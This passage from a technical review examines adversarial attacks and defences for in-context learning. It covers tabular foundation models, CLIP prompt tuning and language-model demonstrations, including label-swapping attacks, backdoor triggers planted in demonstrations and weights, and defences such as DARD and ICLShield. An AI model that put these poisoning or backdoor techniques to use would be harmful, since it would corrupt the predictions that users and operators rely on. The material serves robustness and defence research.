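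The reported computing time is consistent with this, since replaying stored attacks takes negligible time but the paper's main table of defence results required an extra 60 GPU-hours. The researchers presumably tested the CAA-built contexts in the same way.

A fully adaptive attacker would know the new context and also change the attack method to suit the defence. Djilani and colleagues kept the default attack settings throughout, so their attacks were not fully adaptive.

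### What an adaptive evaluation would include

Security researchers have learned to distrust defences tested only against standard attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning for voting, notes that researchers often propose defences after testing them with FGSM and PGD, and adaptive attacks later break them. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) summarises three common mistakes that Carlini and Wagner identified: mistaking masked gradients for robustness, using weak attack settings, and testing too few kinds of attack. The tests of AICL partly avoid the first mistake because they include a search that needs no gradients, but the other two may still apply.

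The quickest test to add would be transferred attacks, because Djilani and colleagues already store the rows they alter and could try them on the defended models in minutes. In some cases, rows made on other networks fooled the undefended TabICL more often than direct attacks did. The attacker could also use transferred rows as starting points for MOEVA.

The attacker should also run MOEVA until recall stops falling. A full CAA attack takes about an hour, and raising MOEVA to 1,000 iterations would increase that to roughly nine or ten hours for each defended model. Testing the eight CAA-built contexts would take about 80 GPU-hours, compared with 459 for the whole study. Simonetto and colleagues found that a longer search can give worse results unless the population also grows, so a thorough test would take even more time.

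Gradient attacks may need repair before they say anything about a defended model. *Busting the Paper Ballot* traces some masking to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Suppose the model's raw score for the correct class is 20 higher than for the other class. The probability of the correct class is then

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻²⁰) ≈ 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹

In standard single precision, this probability, p, rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the correct class's raw score is p − 1, so it becomes zero and the attack can't make progress. A loss based on the raw scores avoids the problem, and *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports success with such a modified loss. Djilani and colleagues observed that TabPFNv2 is sometimes numerically unstable, so checking for this problem would be worthwhile.

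If the true gradient remains unhelpful, an attacker can use a substitute. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that run an image through a compression model before classifying it. One, Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used gradients computed through the defence but failed against gradients from an approximation. Another, CRDR, resisted all the attacks, and those using the true gradient were the most effective or nearly so. Comparing the two kinds of attack can reveal an unhelpful true gradient, because an attacker who has the true gradient should rarely do worse than one with a substitute. For AICL, a substitute gradient could come from the same model with its original context, or from a small network trained to imitate the defended model, as Nassiri and colleagues did for undefended models.

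Measured robustness also depends on how researchers combine attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* tries two adaptive attacks and takes the more successful one as its main result. An attacker who can check the outcome for each row can do better by trying both attacks on every row. If one attack fools rows 1 to 30 out of 100 and the other fools rows 21 to 50, either attack alone leaves recall at 70%, but using both lowers it to 50%.

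Testing at a single radius can also hide problems. Scholten uses binary search to estimate the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds on each row, then plots the results for the whole test set. These estimates are upper limits, since a better attack might succeed at a smaller radius. A larger radius should never make the attacker less successful, so any drop in success reveals a fault in the attack. Scholten found such a drop on a synthetic dataset, where PGD sometimes fooled TabPFNv2 less often when the radius increased.

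The defence also needs a control. The defender could replace the same context rows with copies changed at random within the same radius, then attack the model. If the random copies protected the model as well as the attacked ones, the hours spent on attacks while building the context would be unnecessary.

### The authors' replies

Djilani and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They followed published recommendations for evaluating robustness by using both a gradient attack and a search attack, and they would have missed the failure on URL without the search. They also acknowledge that building a defence with the weaker attack could create a false sense of security under CAA. They respond that AICL using CAPGD still beats AFT using CAPGD. This isn't true for TabPFNv2 on URL, and beating a weak alternative doesn't show that a defence is secure.

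They also argue that their attacker is stronger than most real ones because it knows the weights and the context, and they expect AICL to do better against attackers with less access. But the transferred rows that outperformed direct attacks on TabICL came from attackers who needed neither its weights nor its context. The measured recall is therefore an upper limit on robustness against the best possible attack, and recall could be lower against attackers with less access.

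They expect that testing more datasets would not significantly change the findings, and they describe the HELOC results as consistent with the rest. AICL using CAA helped on all four datasets, but the weaker version raised TabICL's recall under CAA by 20 points on WIDS and not at all on HELOC, so the benefit depends on the data. They also believe that none of the available improvements to TabPFN would remove its basic vulnerability, though they tested only TabPFNv2 and the first TabICL.

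They suggest that AICL could work alongside other defences, including AFT, since AICL changes the context and AFT changes the weights. They leave this to future work. A defender with a frozen model could combine AICL only with methods that don't change the weights.

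## Other ways to tune the context of a frozen model

AICL keeps the same context rows and labels but changes the rows' feature values within a fixed radius. A defender could instead choose which real rows to include in the context, or replace them with artificial rows learned by optimisation. Researchers developed both approaches to raise clean accuracy on tables and tested them on clean or randomly corrupted data, not against an attacker. Research on models that match images with text is closer to a defence, because researchers train part of the model's input on attacked images.

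### Selecting rows and features

In *VIP-COP*, Chen, Ding and Akoglu (2026) search for the subset of rows and features that gives a frozen model the best score on held-out validation rows:

max over C of ROC-AUC( h(X_val | C, θ), Y_val )

C is a part of the labelled table small enough for the model's context, and the same C serves every query. Nobody could try all the subsets of a large table, so the method gives each row and feature i a value φ_i and assumes that the values in a context add up to its score:

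score(C) ≈ Σ φ_i, summed over the items in C

Suppose a context holds two loans out of three. Loans 1 and 2 together score 0.80, loans 1 and 3 score 0.70, and loans 2 and 3 score 0.60. The values that fit these scores are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, so the method would keep loans 1 and 2. With thousands of rows, the values let it rank contexts that it has never tried. The full procedure is:

1. Give every item the same starting value.
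2. Draw a batch of random contexts, choosing item i with a probability proportional to exp(φ_i/τ).
3. Run the frozen model once with each context and measure its ROC-AUC on the validation rows.
4. Adjust the values by a gradient step so that their sums match the measured scores more closely, then return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the items with the largest positive values.

The temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favours items that already look valuable. A low τ can limit the search to a few early favourites, and a high τ spreads it over too many items. The method therefore runs the whole search at several temperatures (seven for 100 rounds with the default setting) and keeps the context with the highest predicted score.

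Chen and colleagues compared the method with five simpler ones, such as random rows and cluster centres, on 38 classification datasets. With the first TabPFN, it improved balanced accuracy (recall averaged over the classes) by 1.5% to 14.7% in relative terms. It also beat all five with TabICLv2, where 100 rounds took about four minutes. Keeping only the 5,000 highest-ranked rows, from a context of up to 48,000, lowered performance by 1.8%.

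The search needs only the model's outputs, so a customer of a hosted model could run it. But it relies on clean validation rows for every score, which limits its value for security. Chen and colleagues' closest test to an attack uses OutFormer, a foundation model that detects outliers by comparing queries with a context of normal rows. They hid real outliers among 6,000 supposedly normal rows and used the method to choose which 3,000 to keep. The table shows ROC-AUC averaged over 83 datasets.

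| Share of outliers in the pool | Random rows | VIP-COP | Planted outliers that VIP-COP removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.705 | 0.765 | – |
| 5% | 0.579 | 0.752 | 67% |
| 20% | 0.525 | 0.690 | 59% |

The method helps a great deal here, but it removes only somewhat more of the outliers than random selection, which would remove 50%. At 20% contamination, 492 of the 1,200 planted rows remain and make up about 16% of the final context.

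A backdoor would probably survive such a filter. In the earlier softmax example, ten trigger rows received 94% of the vote on a triggered query. If the filter left three of them among about 1,000 clean rows, they would still receive about 90%. The filter might not even remove the other seven, because trigger rows hardly affect predictions on clean validation data, so the search has no basis for rejecting them.

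A defender worried about altered queries could replace the clean score in step 3 with a score on attacked validation rows. A ten-step gradient attack from two starting points would need gradients and multiply the work by at least 20, so the four-minute search would take more than an hour. MOEVA needs no gradients, but it makes about 10,000 predictions per row, so the search would take about four weeks.

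Selecting features takes much less computation. If the defender drops every feature that the attacker can change, the attacker can't affect the prediction by changing the query, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. On the loan dataset LCLD, this would leave the 19 features that an applicant doesn't control. The defender loses whatever clean accuracy the dropped features contributed, but can measure this loss without running any attack. VIP-COP would not find this context by itself, since it ranks features by how well they predict on clean data.

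### Selecting rows for each query

In *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, Ning, Biloš and colleagues (2026) used the queries to choose the context of a frozen TabPFN-3. They selected the 500 rows that each query attended to most in the last layer, grouped queries whose selected rows were similar, and predicted each group from its combined rows. As a control, they used random contexts of the same size. The table gives log loss (lower is better) on three large datasets.

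| Dataset | All rows | Rows chosen by attention | Random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker-Hand | 0.393 | 0.047 | 0.527 |
| Covertype | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.161 |
| COMET_MC | 0.015 | 0.230 | 0.016 |

The choice of context rows clearly matters, but a rule that helps on two tables fails badly on the third. On COMET_MC, a typical group of about 2,270 queries shared fewer than 1,000 distinct rows, and a class that makes up 1.7% of the table filled about 40% of the context. Restoring the class proportions reduced the loss only to 0.127. On 15 smaller datasets, the rule clearly improved results on two and worsened them on two.

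Choosing rows this way would also create new vulnerabilities. When thousands of queries rely on the same few hundred rows, those rows are attractive targets for poisoning. The groups also depend on which queries arrive together, as Ning and colleagues point out. An attacker who submits many queries might therefore influence the context used for other people's queries. A fixed context like VIP-COP's does not depend on which queries arrive together.

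### Learning artificial rows

The first TabPFN could read only about 1,000 rows, and in 2024 two groups tried to compress larger tables into contexts of that size. Ma, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Data Distillation with TabPFN*, start with 1,000 random training rows, spread equally over the classes. They use the real rows as queries, and treat the feature values in the context as the quantities to learn:

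min over X_art of E[ −log p_θ(y | x, X_art, Y_art) ]

Here p_θ is the probability that the frozen model gives to the correct label y, X_art holds the artificial rows' features, and Y_art holds their labels, which don't change. At each step, the gradient passes back through the frozen network to X_art, which the optimiser then adjusts. On 48 datasets with 2,000 to 200,000 rows, median accuracy with the artificial rows was 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for TabPFN with 1,000 random rows and 92.3% for a tuned XGBoost.

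TabPFN first converts each row into a long vector, and *TuneTables* (Feuer, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2024) learns 10 or 1,000 of these vectors directly, again with fixed labels. The learned vectors can accompany real rows or replace them. Across 98 datasets, TuneTables reached a mean accuracy of 86.0%, ahead of the tree-based methods CatBoost (85.6%) and XGBoost (85.4%), but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. The result doesn't reflect learned contexts alone, because the method uses the ordinary TabPFN for small datasets where that works better and retrains the model's output layers when a dataset has more than ten classes.

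The gains may have come mainly from getting around the old limit on rows. Ning and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they learned artificial rows for TabPFN-3, which can read a million real ones. But they added the learned rows to the full context instead of replacing it, so they didn't repeat the 2024 experiments exactly. *End-to-End Compression for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also compresses the context into a few vectors, but it trains the model along with the compression, which a defender with a frozen model can't do.

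A more successful recent method learns a correction to the input instead of new rows. Nguyen, Jawhar and Chesneau (2026), in *TFM-Retouche*, pass the data through a small trainable function before it reaches a frozen TabICLv2:

g(x) = x + α ⊙ (δ(x) − x)

In this formula δ is a small neural network, not an attack, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. The vector α sets how far each feature may move, and it starts at 0.02 to keep the first corrections tiny. After training, the method discards the correction unless it improves the score on held-out data by at least 0.5%. This check resembles the optional one for AICL but uses clean scores. With some tuning and averaging over several models, this version of TabICLv2 ranked first on TabArena-Lite, a benchmark of 51 datasets.

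### Why better clean accuracy may not help

These experiments show that tuning the context can change a frozen model's clean accuracy by several points, but we can't infer from them whether robust accuracy rises or falls, because the two can move in opposite directions.

In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, the clean rule relies mostly on the fragile second feature. Suppose the defender tries to show the model where the classes meet by selecting, from each class, the half of the rows whose second feature lies closest to the other class. The average of the second feature falls from 0.2 to 0.12, but its variance falls much more, from 0.01 to 0.0036. An idealised learner that divides the average by the variance therefore raises the weight of this feature from 20 to 33.

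| Context | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All rows | 98.7 | 32.6 |
| Half nearest the other class | 98.6 | 25.2 |

A defender who looked only at clean accuracy would see almost no difference. Selection could in principle help by imitating the context of moved rows that gave the best robust rule. In that context, the second feature averages about 0.007, nearly two standard deviations from the original centre. Only about 2.6% of genuine rows lie that far out, or 260 in a table of 10,000, so the defender would soon run out of suitable rows but could create as many artificial ones as needed.

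Learned rows may make a model less robust. Both methods from 2024 minimise loss on clean data, and in Kumano's theory the rule that does best on clean data is often not the most robust one. The better a method minimises clean loss, the closer it may bring the model to a fragile rule. Nobody knows whether this happens in TabPFN, so a defender can't assume that a context learned for accuracy is harmless.

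The remedy is to put the attack into the objective:

min over X_art of E[ max over δ of −log p_θ(y | x + δ, X_art, Y_art) ]

Each update to the artificial rows in this method lowers the loss on attacked queries, a step that AICL lacks. Feuer and colleagues provide some evidence that a learned context can serve a goal besides accuracy. They added a penalty for giving positive predictions more often to one social group than another. Across four datasets, the average gap between groups fell from 0.183 to 0.109, while accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 84.0%. Robustness is a harder goal because it concerns the worst permitted change to each query, not an average over groups. The optimiser could also lower the loss on attacked queries through gradient masking, so the finished context would need the same adaptive tests as AICL.

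### Learning prompts on attacked images

Several groups have applied an objective of this kind to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP has one encoder that turns an image x into a vector z(x) and another that turns a description of each class c into a vector t_c. It predicts the class whose description is most similar to the image:

predicted class = argmax over c of cos( z(x), t_c )

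CLIP doesn't read labelled examples when it predicts, so this isn't in-context learning. But the defender is in a similar position, with fixed weights and an input to adjust. In prompt tuning, the usual wording around the class name gives way to learned vectors v_1, …, v_M, which need not correspond to any words. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) warns that ordinary prompt tuning leaves the model vulnerable to attacked images. Adversarial prompt tuning therefore learns the vectors on such images:

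min over v of E[ max over δ of L( x + δ, y; v ) ]

*Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) cites earlier work which found that CLIP's robustness changes a lot with the wording of the prompt, so there is some reason to expect that tuning the prompt can improve robustness. The same paper criticises the original adversarial prompt tuning method for leaving clean images out of training, which means that nothing in the training objective protects clean accuracy.

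A text prompt has a hard limit, however, because it never changes the image vector. Suppose that two images from different classes have vectors z_1 and z_2 of length 1, and that an attack within the budget can move either vector by up to r in any direction. The text vectors only decide where the boundary between the classes runs. The best boundary lies halfway between the images, so no text prompt can protect both if

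r > ‖z_1 − z_2‖ / 2

If the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, half the distance between them is about 0.32. If the encoder lets the attacker move a vector by 0.4, every text prompt would fail on this pair. Adversarial training of the encoder could reduce that movement to, say, 0.1, and then many prompts would work, perhaps including the handwritten one.

High robust accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the prompt made the model robust. A fair comparison changes only the prompt and keeps the encoder, the budget and the attack the same. If a handwritten prompt does nearly as well as the tuned one on an adversarially trained encoder, most of the robustness comes from the encoder, and the result is of little use to a defender whose frozen encoder has had only standard training.

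Learned vectors can also be added to the image encoder's input, alongside the image patches. Unlike text prompts, they can change how the frozen encoder processes an attacked image. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) learns image and text prompts together, and *MoAPT* (2025) lists earlier methods that tune either kind or both. Such prompts may need a lot of data to work on new tasks. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) attributes one earlier method's robustness on unseen tasks to tuning on a large general dataset such as ImageNet.

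Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) assumes an attacker who knows the weights of both encoders but doesn't know that the defender has tuned the prompt. Such an attacker can push an image away from its original vector or from the standard description of its class. An attacker who knew the learned prompt could target the boundary the model actually uses, so accuracy against the less informed attacker may overstate the model's robustness. The tests of AICL assumed a more informed attacker, who knows the finished context.

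### Overfitting and inspection

The methods differ in how much of the context they can alter.

| Method | What it changes | Limit on the change | Does each item match a real example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP-COP | Which rows and features to include | Genuine values only | Yes |
| AICL | Feature values of some rows | A fixed radius around each row | Nearly |
| Data distillation | All feature values of artificial rows | None | No |
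| TuneTables | Vectors inside the model | None | No |
| Adversarial prompt tuning | Vectors in place of prompt text | None | No |

More freedom in constructing the context makes a robust one easier to find, if one exists, but also makes overfitting easier. Choosing 1,000 rows from 10,000 can encode at most about 4,700 bits about the training data. If the table has 28 features, 1,000 artificial rows contain 28,000 free numbers, or nearly 900,000 bits at standard precision. An optimiser uses only part of this capacity, but the difference is large. Feuer and colleagues found that TuneTables did not improve on TabPFN for small datasets, and they suspect overfitting. Adding the real rows back sometimes helped there. In adversarial tuning, a context can overfit to the attack as well as to the data, as the AICL contexts built with CAPGD seem to have done on URL. VIP-COP couldn't invent rows to suit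 one attack, but it could still choose rows that happen to suit it.

A context that can be tuned more freely is also harder to check. Every row that VIP-COP keeps is a real record, so a lender, for example, can look up a loan and confirm its label. Users can also check its feature rankings against other evidence. On a dataset of crime rates, the four features it ranked highest were the four most strongly correlated with violent crime.

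Learned rows can look informative but be hard to interpret. For a breast cancer dataset, Feuer and colleagues learned a context of just two rows that gave 100% accuracy. The malignant example had higher values for every feature, which agrees with the idea that high values indicate cancer. But learned rows skip the preprocessing that real rows go through, so a doctor couldn't read their values directly as a patient's measurements.

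An artificial row also has no true label to verify, and it may legitimately break the rules of its domain. The usual checks for odd values and wrong labels therefore can't separate a useful artificial row from a forged one. A lender who received a learned context from a contractor would have to test for a backdoor by studying the model's behaviour, without knowing the trigger.

A forged record also becomes harder to remove. Once an optimiser has used it to learn 1,000 artificial rows, the record's influence may be spread across all of them, so the lender can't just delete the record and has to learn the context again without it.

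## Changing the demonstrations given to a language model

A language model's context rows are demonstrations, which are solved examples written out before the question. A defender can read them, unlike the learned rows and vectors that some tabular methods use. But a prompt usually holds only a few demonstrations, so each can have far more influence than one row among thousands.

### How text changes the problem

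Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, used eight demonstrations in their main tests, so one altered demonstration makes up 12.5% of the context. One row in the 2,000-row contexts of Nassiri and colleagues makes up only 0.05%.

Text has no ε-ball either, because an attacker can't move a word by 0.3. Standard attacks find the words that most affect the prediction and try replacements until it changes. Yu and colleagues used three of these attacks on the query. TextBugger introduces typos and nearby words, TextFooler substitutes words with similar meanings and the same part of speech, and BERT-Attack uses the language model BERT to generate replacements. The budget limits how many words may change or how much the meaning may change.

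These limits don't guarantee that the true label stays the same. In one example from RTE, a dataset for testing whether a passage supports a statement, TextFooler changed "judges" to "magistrates" and a death sentence to a "death condemnation". Students who judged 100 RTE examples after such attacks still got 82% to 87% of them right, so most of the edits probably preserved the meaning.

The order of the examples can change a language model's answer, but it has no effect in linear attention, which adds up its rows. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) lists order among the known causes of unstable results, along with the choice of examples and labels. Eight demonstrations have 40,320 possible orders, and a defender has to pick one. Results from a single draw of demonstrations can also be misleading. On the film-review dataset MR, accuracy under one attack averaged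 22.8% over three random draws, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

### Attacks on the demonstrations

The first attacks of this kind edited only the words of the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues (2023) found that models became less robust as the number of demonstrations grew. Yu and colleagues found the same trend on RTE, where the same attack removed 11% of clean accuracy with two demonstrations and 19% with sixteen. Anwar and colleagues found that longer contexts made models more robust, but they kept the number of attacked examples fixed. In the attacks above, every extra demonstration gives the attacker more text to edit.

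*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) considered attackers who alter the dataset from which a system retrieves its demonstrations. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) planted backdoors in correctly labeled demonstrations, so checking only the labels would not reveal them. It reported an average success rate above 95%.

Changing the demonstrations' labels does more damage than editing their words. Yu and colleagues built an attack that measures how much each demonstration's label affects the prediction, then swaps the most influential labels. They define success as the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes. With Llama-2-7B and random demonstrations, the average success rate over six datasets was 89% for swapped labels, 60% when the overall mix of labels had to stay the same, and 24% for edited words. Replacing half of the example pool with unrelated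 news sentences removed only 4% of clean accuracy.

Newer models seem to resist poisoned demonstrations better, though the evidence is limited. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested the backdoor attack from *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* on SST-2, another set of film reviews. The attack succeeded on 93% of triggered inputs with Llama-2-7B, 48% with Llama-3-8B and 7% with GPT-4o. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the attack always succeeded on OPT-66B, an older model with 66 billion weights.

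GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about 2026 models. Promptfoo's *Adversarial RAG Context Poisoning*, an entry in the security vendor's database, lists GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 among the systems affected by misleading evidence in health question answering, but that attack uses retrieved documents rather than labelled demonstrations.

### Retrieving similar demonstrations

A system can retrieve the training examples most similar to each query and use them as demonstrations, instead of choosing demonstrations at random. Yu and colleagues compared three retrievers. BM25 matches words, while SBERT and Instructor compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The table gives average percentages over the six datasets. All columns after clean accuracy are attack success rates, so lower is better.

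| Demonstrations | Clean accuracy | Query attacked | Demonstration words edited | Labels swapped | Labels swapped, same mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.9 | 59.0 | 24.1 | 88.8 | 59.8 |
| BM25 | 81.4 | 54.9 | 27.7 | 90.6 | 53.0 |
| SBERT | 83.2 | 54.9 | 31.5 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| Instructor | 82.6 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 88.9 | 56.4 |

Retrieval makes attacks on the query 4 to 5 points less successful but edits to the demonstrations 4 to 7 points more successful. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model relies too heavily on demonstrations that resemble the query. The last column doesn't fit this explanation well, because when the mix of labels had to stay the same, retrieval increased the attack's success on three datasets and reduced it on the other three.

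He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, found that retrieving demonstrations can also lower accuracy when no attacker has altered them. They tested natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On adversarial test sets, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 61.4% with ordinary demonstrations, 58.1% with embedding retrieval and 56.0% with BM25 retrieval. But on SNLI, an ordinary test set, embedding retrieval raised its accuracy from 71.9% to 75.0%.

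The two studies use different kinds of adversarial input. Yu and colleagues edited ordinary questions until the model failed, so a similar training example would often still have the right label. By contrast, He and colleagues used fixed collections of difficult questions, several of which target superficial cues, so the examples that look most similar may point to the wrong answer.

### Adding attacked examples to the pool

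Yu and colleagues' defence, Demonstration Augmentation Retrieval Defences (DARD), adds attacked examples to the pool that the retriever searches. The model's weights stay fixed. The procedure is:

1. For each test question, retrieve the eight most similar training examples, then merge the results and remove duplicates.
2. Place each of these examples after a single demonstration and attack it with TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack.
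3. Keep the altered copies that fool the model and add them to the pool with their correct labels.
4. For each query, retrieve eight demonstrations from the enlarged pool, using at most one version of any example.

Without the restriction in step 4, most of the retrieved demonstrations were variants of the same example, which lowered both accuracy and robustness.

The paper reports attacking 7,293 distinct examples and keeping 16,206 altered copies. These counts can't be for RTE, the dataset in the experiment, because the paper lists only 2,489 RTE training examples. The same passage reports 872 test questions, the figure for SST-2.

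The table shows accuracy on RTE with Llama-2-7B, in percent, before and after adding DARD to each retriever.

| Retriever | Clean | TextBugger | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 71.5 → 74.4 | 22.4 → 31.0 | 26.4 → 36.1 | 6.9 → 15.4 |
| SBERT | 72.2 → 74.2 | 11.9 → 30.5 | 12.3 → 41.2 | 1.4 → 20.3 |
| Instructor | 73.3 → 71.4 | 15.9 → 22.1 | 20.2 → 27.3 | 2.4 → 11.2 |

The average attack success rate fell from 74% to 63% with BM25, from 88% to 59% with SBERT and from 82% to 72% with Instructor. The paper's headline reduction of 15 points compares DARD using SBERT with undefended BM25, so it understates the gain for SBERT and overstates it for the other two. (The paper also gives a clean accuracy of 72.2% for DARD with SBERT in one table, but its success rates fit the 74.2% in another.)

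Clean accuracy changed by less than 3 points. RTE has 277 test questions, so the largest change amounts to about eight answers and could be due to chance.

DARD was also about as robust as adversarial training, which changes the model's weights. DARD with SBERT averaged 30.7% accuracy under the three attacks, compared with 30.5% for an adversarially trained model, though the latter had a higher clean accuracy of 77.2%. Random additions and deletions of text, which Yu and colleagues adapted from another defence, changed accuracy under attack by at most about 3 points, while DARD with the same retriever, BM25, raised it by 9 to 10 points. This suggests that the content of the attacked copies matters.

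Even so, the defended model is far from secure. DARD's best result on RTE was 41%, which is worse than random guessing. RTE has two labels, so guessing would score about 50% under any attack.

The experiment also favours the defence in two ways. The defender used the test questions to decide which training examples to attack, although a real defender wouldn't know future queries. Attacking the whole training set would avoid this but take more computation. The defender also built the pool with the same three attacks that the test used, so the results don't show whether DARD would stop a different one.

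### Whether DARD supports the case for AICL

DARD and AICL both give a frozen model attacked examples with correct labels, and both raised accuracy under attack while reducing accuracy on clean inputs only a little. But AICL prepares one context for all queries, while DARD's retriever assembles a new one for each.

Most of DARD's gain may therefore come from the retriever. An attacked query contains unusual words or typos, and a search for similar text may return attacked copies with the same oddities. The prompt would then contain correctly labelled examples altered in the same way as the query. With the same language model and attacks, the average gain under attack ranged from 7 points with Instructor to 22 with SBERT, so the choice of examples clearly has a large effect.

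AICL could work in a similar way inside the network, if TabPFNv2's attention gives more weight to the attacked copies that most resemble an altered query. DARD is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it, because a separate program picks the similar examples before the language model runs.

DARD also doesn't test AICL's repeated attacks on a changing context. It attacks each example once, preceded by a single demonstration, and never checks whether the new pool has changed which attacks work.

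Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving every query the same eight demonstrations, first in their original form and then as attacked copies, and rerunning the attacks each time. If the attacked copies helped, the model itself would be benefiting from them, as AICL assumes. If they didn't, the retriever would explain most of the improvement. Until someone runs that experiment, DARD supports AICL only by showing that attacked examples can help a frozen model resist the attacks that produced them.

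### Adding written explanations

He and colleagues kept ordinary examples but added a short explanation of each label. They showed ChatGPT one example per label with a human-written explanation, then asked it to explain new labelled examples. They put eight of these new examples, with their explanations, in the target model's prompt. The model had to produce an explanation as well as a label for the query.

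The table shows the percent accuracy on SNLI and the average percent accuracy over seven adversarial inference datasets. The averages count the three rounds of one dataset separately, as He and colleagues do.

| Model | SNLI, no explanations | SNLI, ChatGPT's | Adversarial, no explanations | Adversarial, human-written | Adversarial, ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 61.8 | 45.1 | 49.5 | 53.4 |
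| Zephyr 7B | 67.1 | 74.2 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 63.7 |
| Vicuna 30B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 57.8 | 56.5 | 63.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.3 | 74.2 | 58.6 | 56.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71.9 | 75.5 | 61.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |

ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy on the adversarial sets by 4 to 8 points in all five models. For Zephyr and Llama 2, accuracy on SNLI rose by at least as much, so these models may just have become better at the task. The other three gained much more on the adversarial sets than on SNLI, which is better evidence of robustness.

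The explanations have to be relevant. When He and colleagues shuffled them so they no longer matched their examples, GPT-3.5-turbo did worse than with no explanations at all. ChatGPT wrote longer explanations when it had no human-written ones to imitate, and these often lowered accuracy. Asking for shorter ones raised Mistral's average accuracy over all the test sets from 46.4% to 56.2%. When the prompt contained human-written explanations, Zephyr's explanations for new questions often just copied the question, which may be why the human-written ones helped less.

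In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) extended the method by having the model explore explanations for every possible label. They reported better results on data unlike the demonstrations, which supports the general approach. But He and colleagues chose their test sets in advance, so no attacker searched for questions that would defeat the explanations.

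### Clean demonstrations against backdoors

Demonstrations can also counter a backdoor in the model's weights. *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that someone poisoned the model's training data and that the defender can't retrain the model. For each query, the defender adds correctly labelled examples from a trusted pool and leaves any trigger in the query untouched.

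They trained Llama-2-7B on data with 10% poisoned examples, using four kinds of trigger, then supplied five demonstrations per class. The table shows attack success followed by clean accuracy, in percent, for SST-2 and for TREC, which sorts questions into six types.

| Trigger | SST-2, no defence | SST-2, random examples | SST-2, with explanations | TREC, no defence | TREC, random examples | TREC, with explanations |
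|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.1 / 96.6 | 17.3 / 95.8 | 10.3 / 97.2 | 99.2 / 97.2 | 39.5 / 90.0 | 12.0 / 90.6 |
| Fixed sentence | 99.0 / 96.5 | 60.0 / 94.1 | 52.9 / 96.5 | 100 / 96.8 | 2.0 / 91.2 | 0.2 / 89.0 |
| Biblical style | 69.1 / 96.6 | 38.5 / 95.6 | 27.6 / 97.0 | 52.3 / 96.2 | 0.4 / 89.2 | 0.0 / 88.8 |
| Unusual syntax | 100 / 96.3 | 55.0 / 95.5 | 40.5 / 97.1 | 100 / 97.2 | 5.7 / 88.6 | 0.2 / 88.6 |

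The defence works better on TREC, but using five examples per class gives the model 30 demonstrations on TREC and only 10 on SST-2. Attack success also counts only the attacker's chosen label, so on TREC, which has six labels, the model could avoid that label and still be wrong. Clean accuracy on TREC fell by 6 to 9 points.

Similar examples were less effective than random ones in 8 of the 12 combinations of trigger and dataset, so the advantage of retrieval against edited queries doesn't carry over to this problem.

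Other experiments provide some support. Mo and colleagues also reduced backdoor success in Llama-3-8B with demonstrations from unrelated tasks, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites separate work in which clean demonstrations helped against some attacks on instruction tuning. An attacker who expected this defence could try to train a backdoor that survives clean demonstrations, which would be a harder test of the defence.

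Ren and colleagues address backdoors in the demonstrations themselves. Their defence, ICLShield, leaves the poisoned examples in place and adds clean ones. They assume that the model weighs up two rules, the real task and the backdoor. With m poisoned and n clean examples, the odds in favour of the real task are

R = R₀ · pᵐ · cⁿ

and the attack's success probability is at most 1/(1 + R). R₀ is the odds before any examples. Each poisoned example multiplies the odds by p, which is below 1, and each clean one multiplies them by c, which is at least 1.

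Suppose R₀ = 1, p = 0.1 and c = 2 (invented figures). With two poisoned and four clean examples, R = 0.16 and the limit is 86%. Six more clean examples raise R to 10.24 and lower the limit to 9%. But if c = 1, extra clean examples have no effect. This can happen when a clean example has nothing in common with the trigger, because the backdoor rule then gives the same answer as the real task.

ICLShield therefore chooses half of the added examples for their similarity to the poisoned prompt, since similar examples may resemble the unknown trigger. For the other half, it chooses examples whose correct labels the model predicts confidently. On SST-2 with GPT-Neo-1.3B, using both criteria lowered attack success from 92.2% to 36.0%. Similarity alone lowered it to 43.9% and confidence alone to 38.5%, while random clean examples helped less.

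| Model and dataset | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B, SST-2 | 99.5 → 38.4 | 90.0 → 85.8 |
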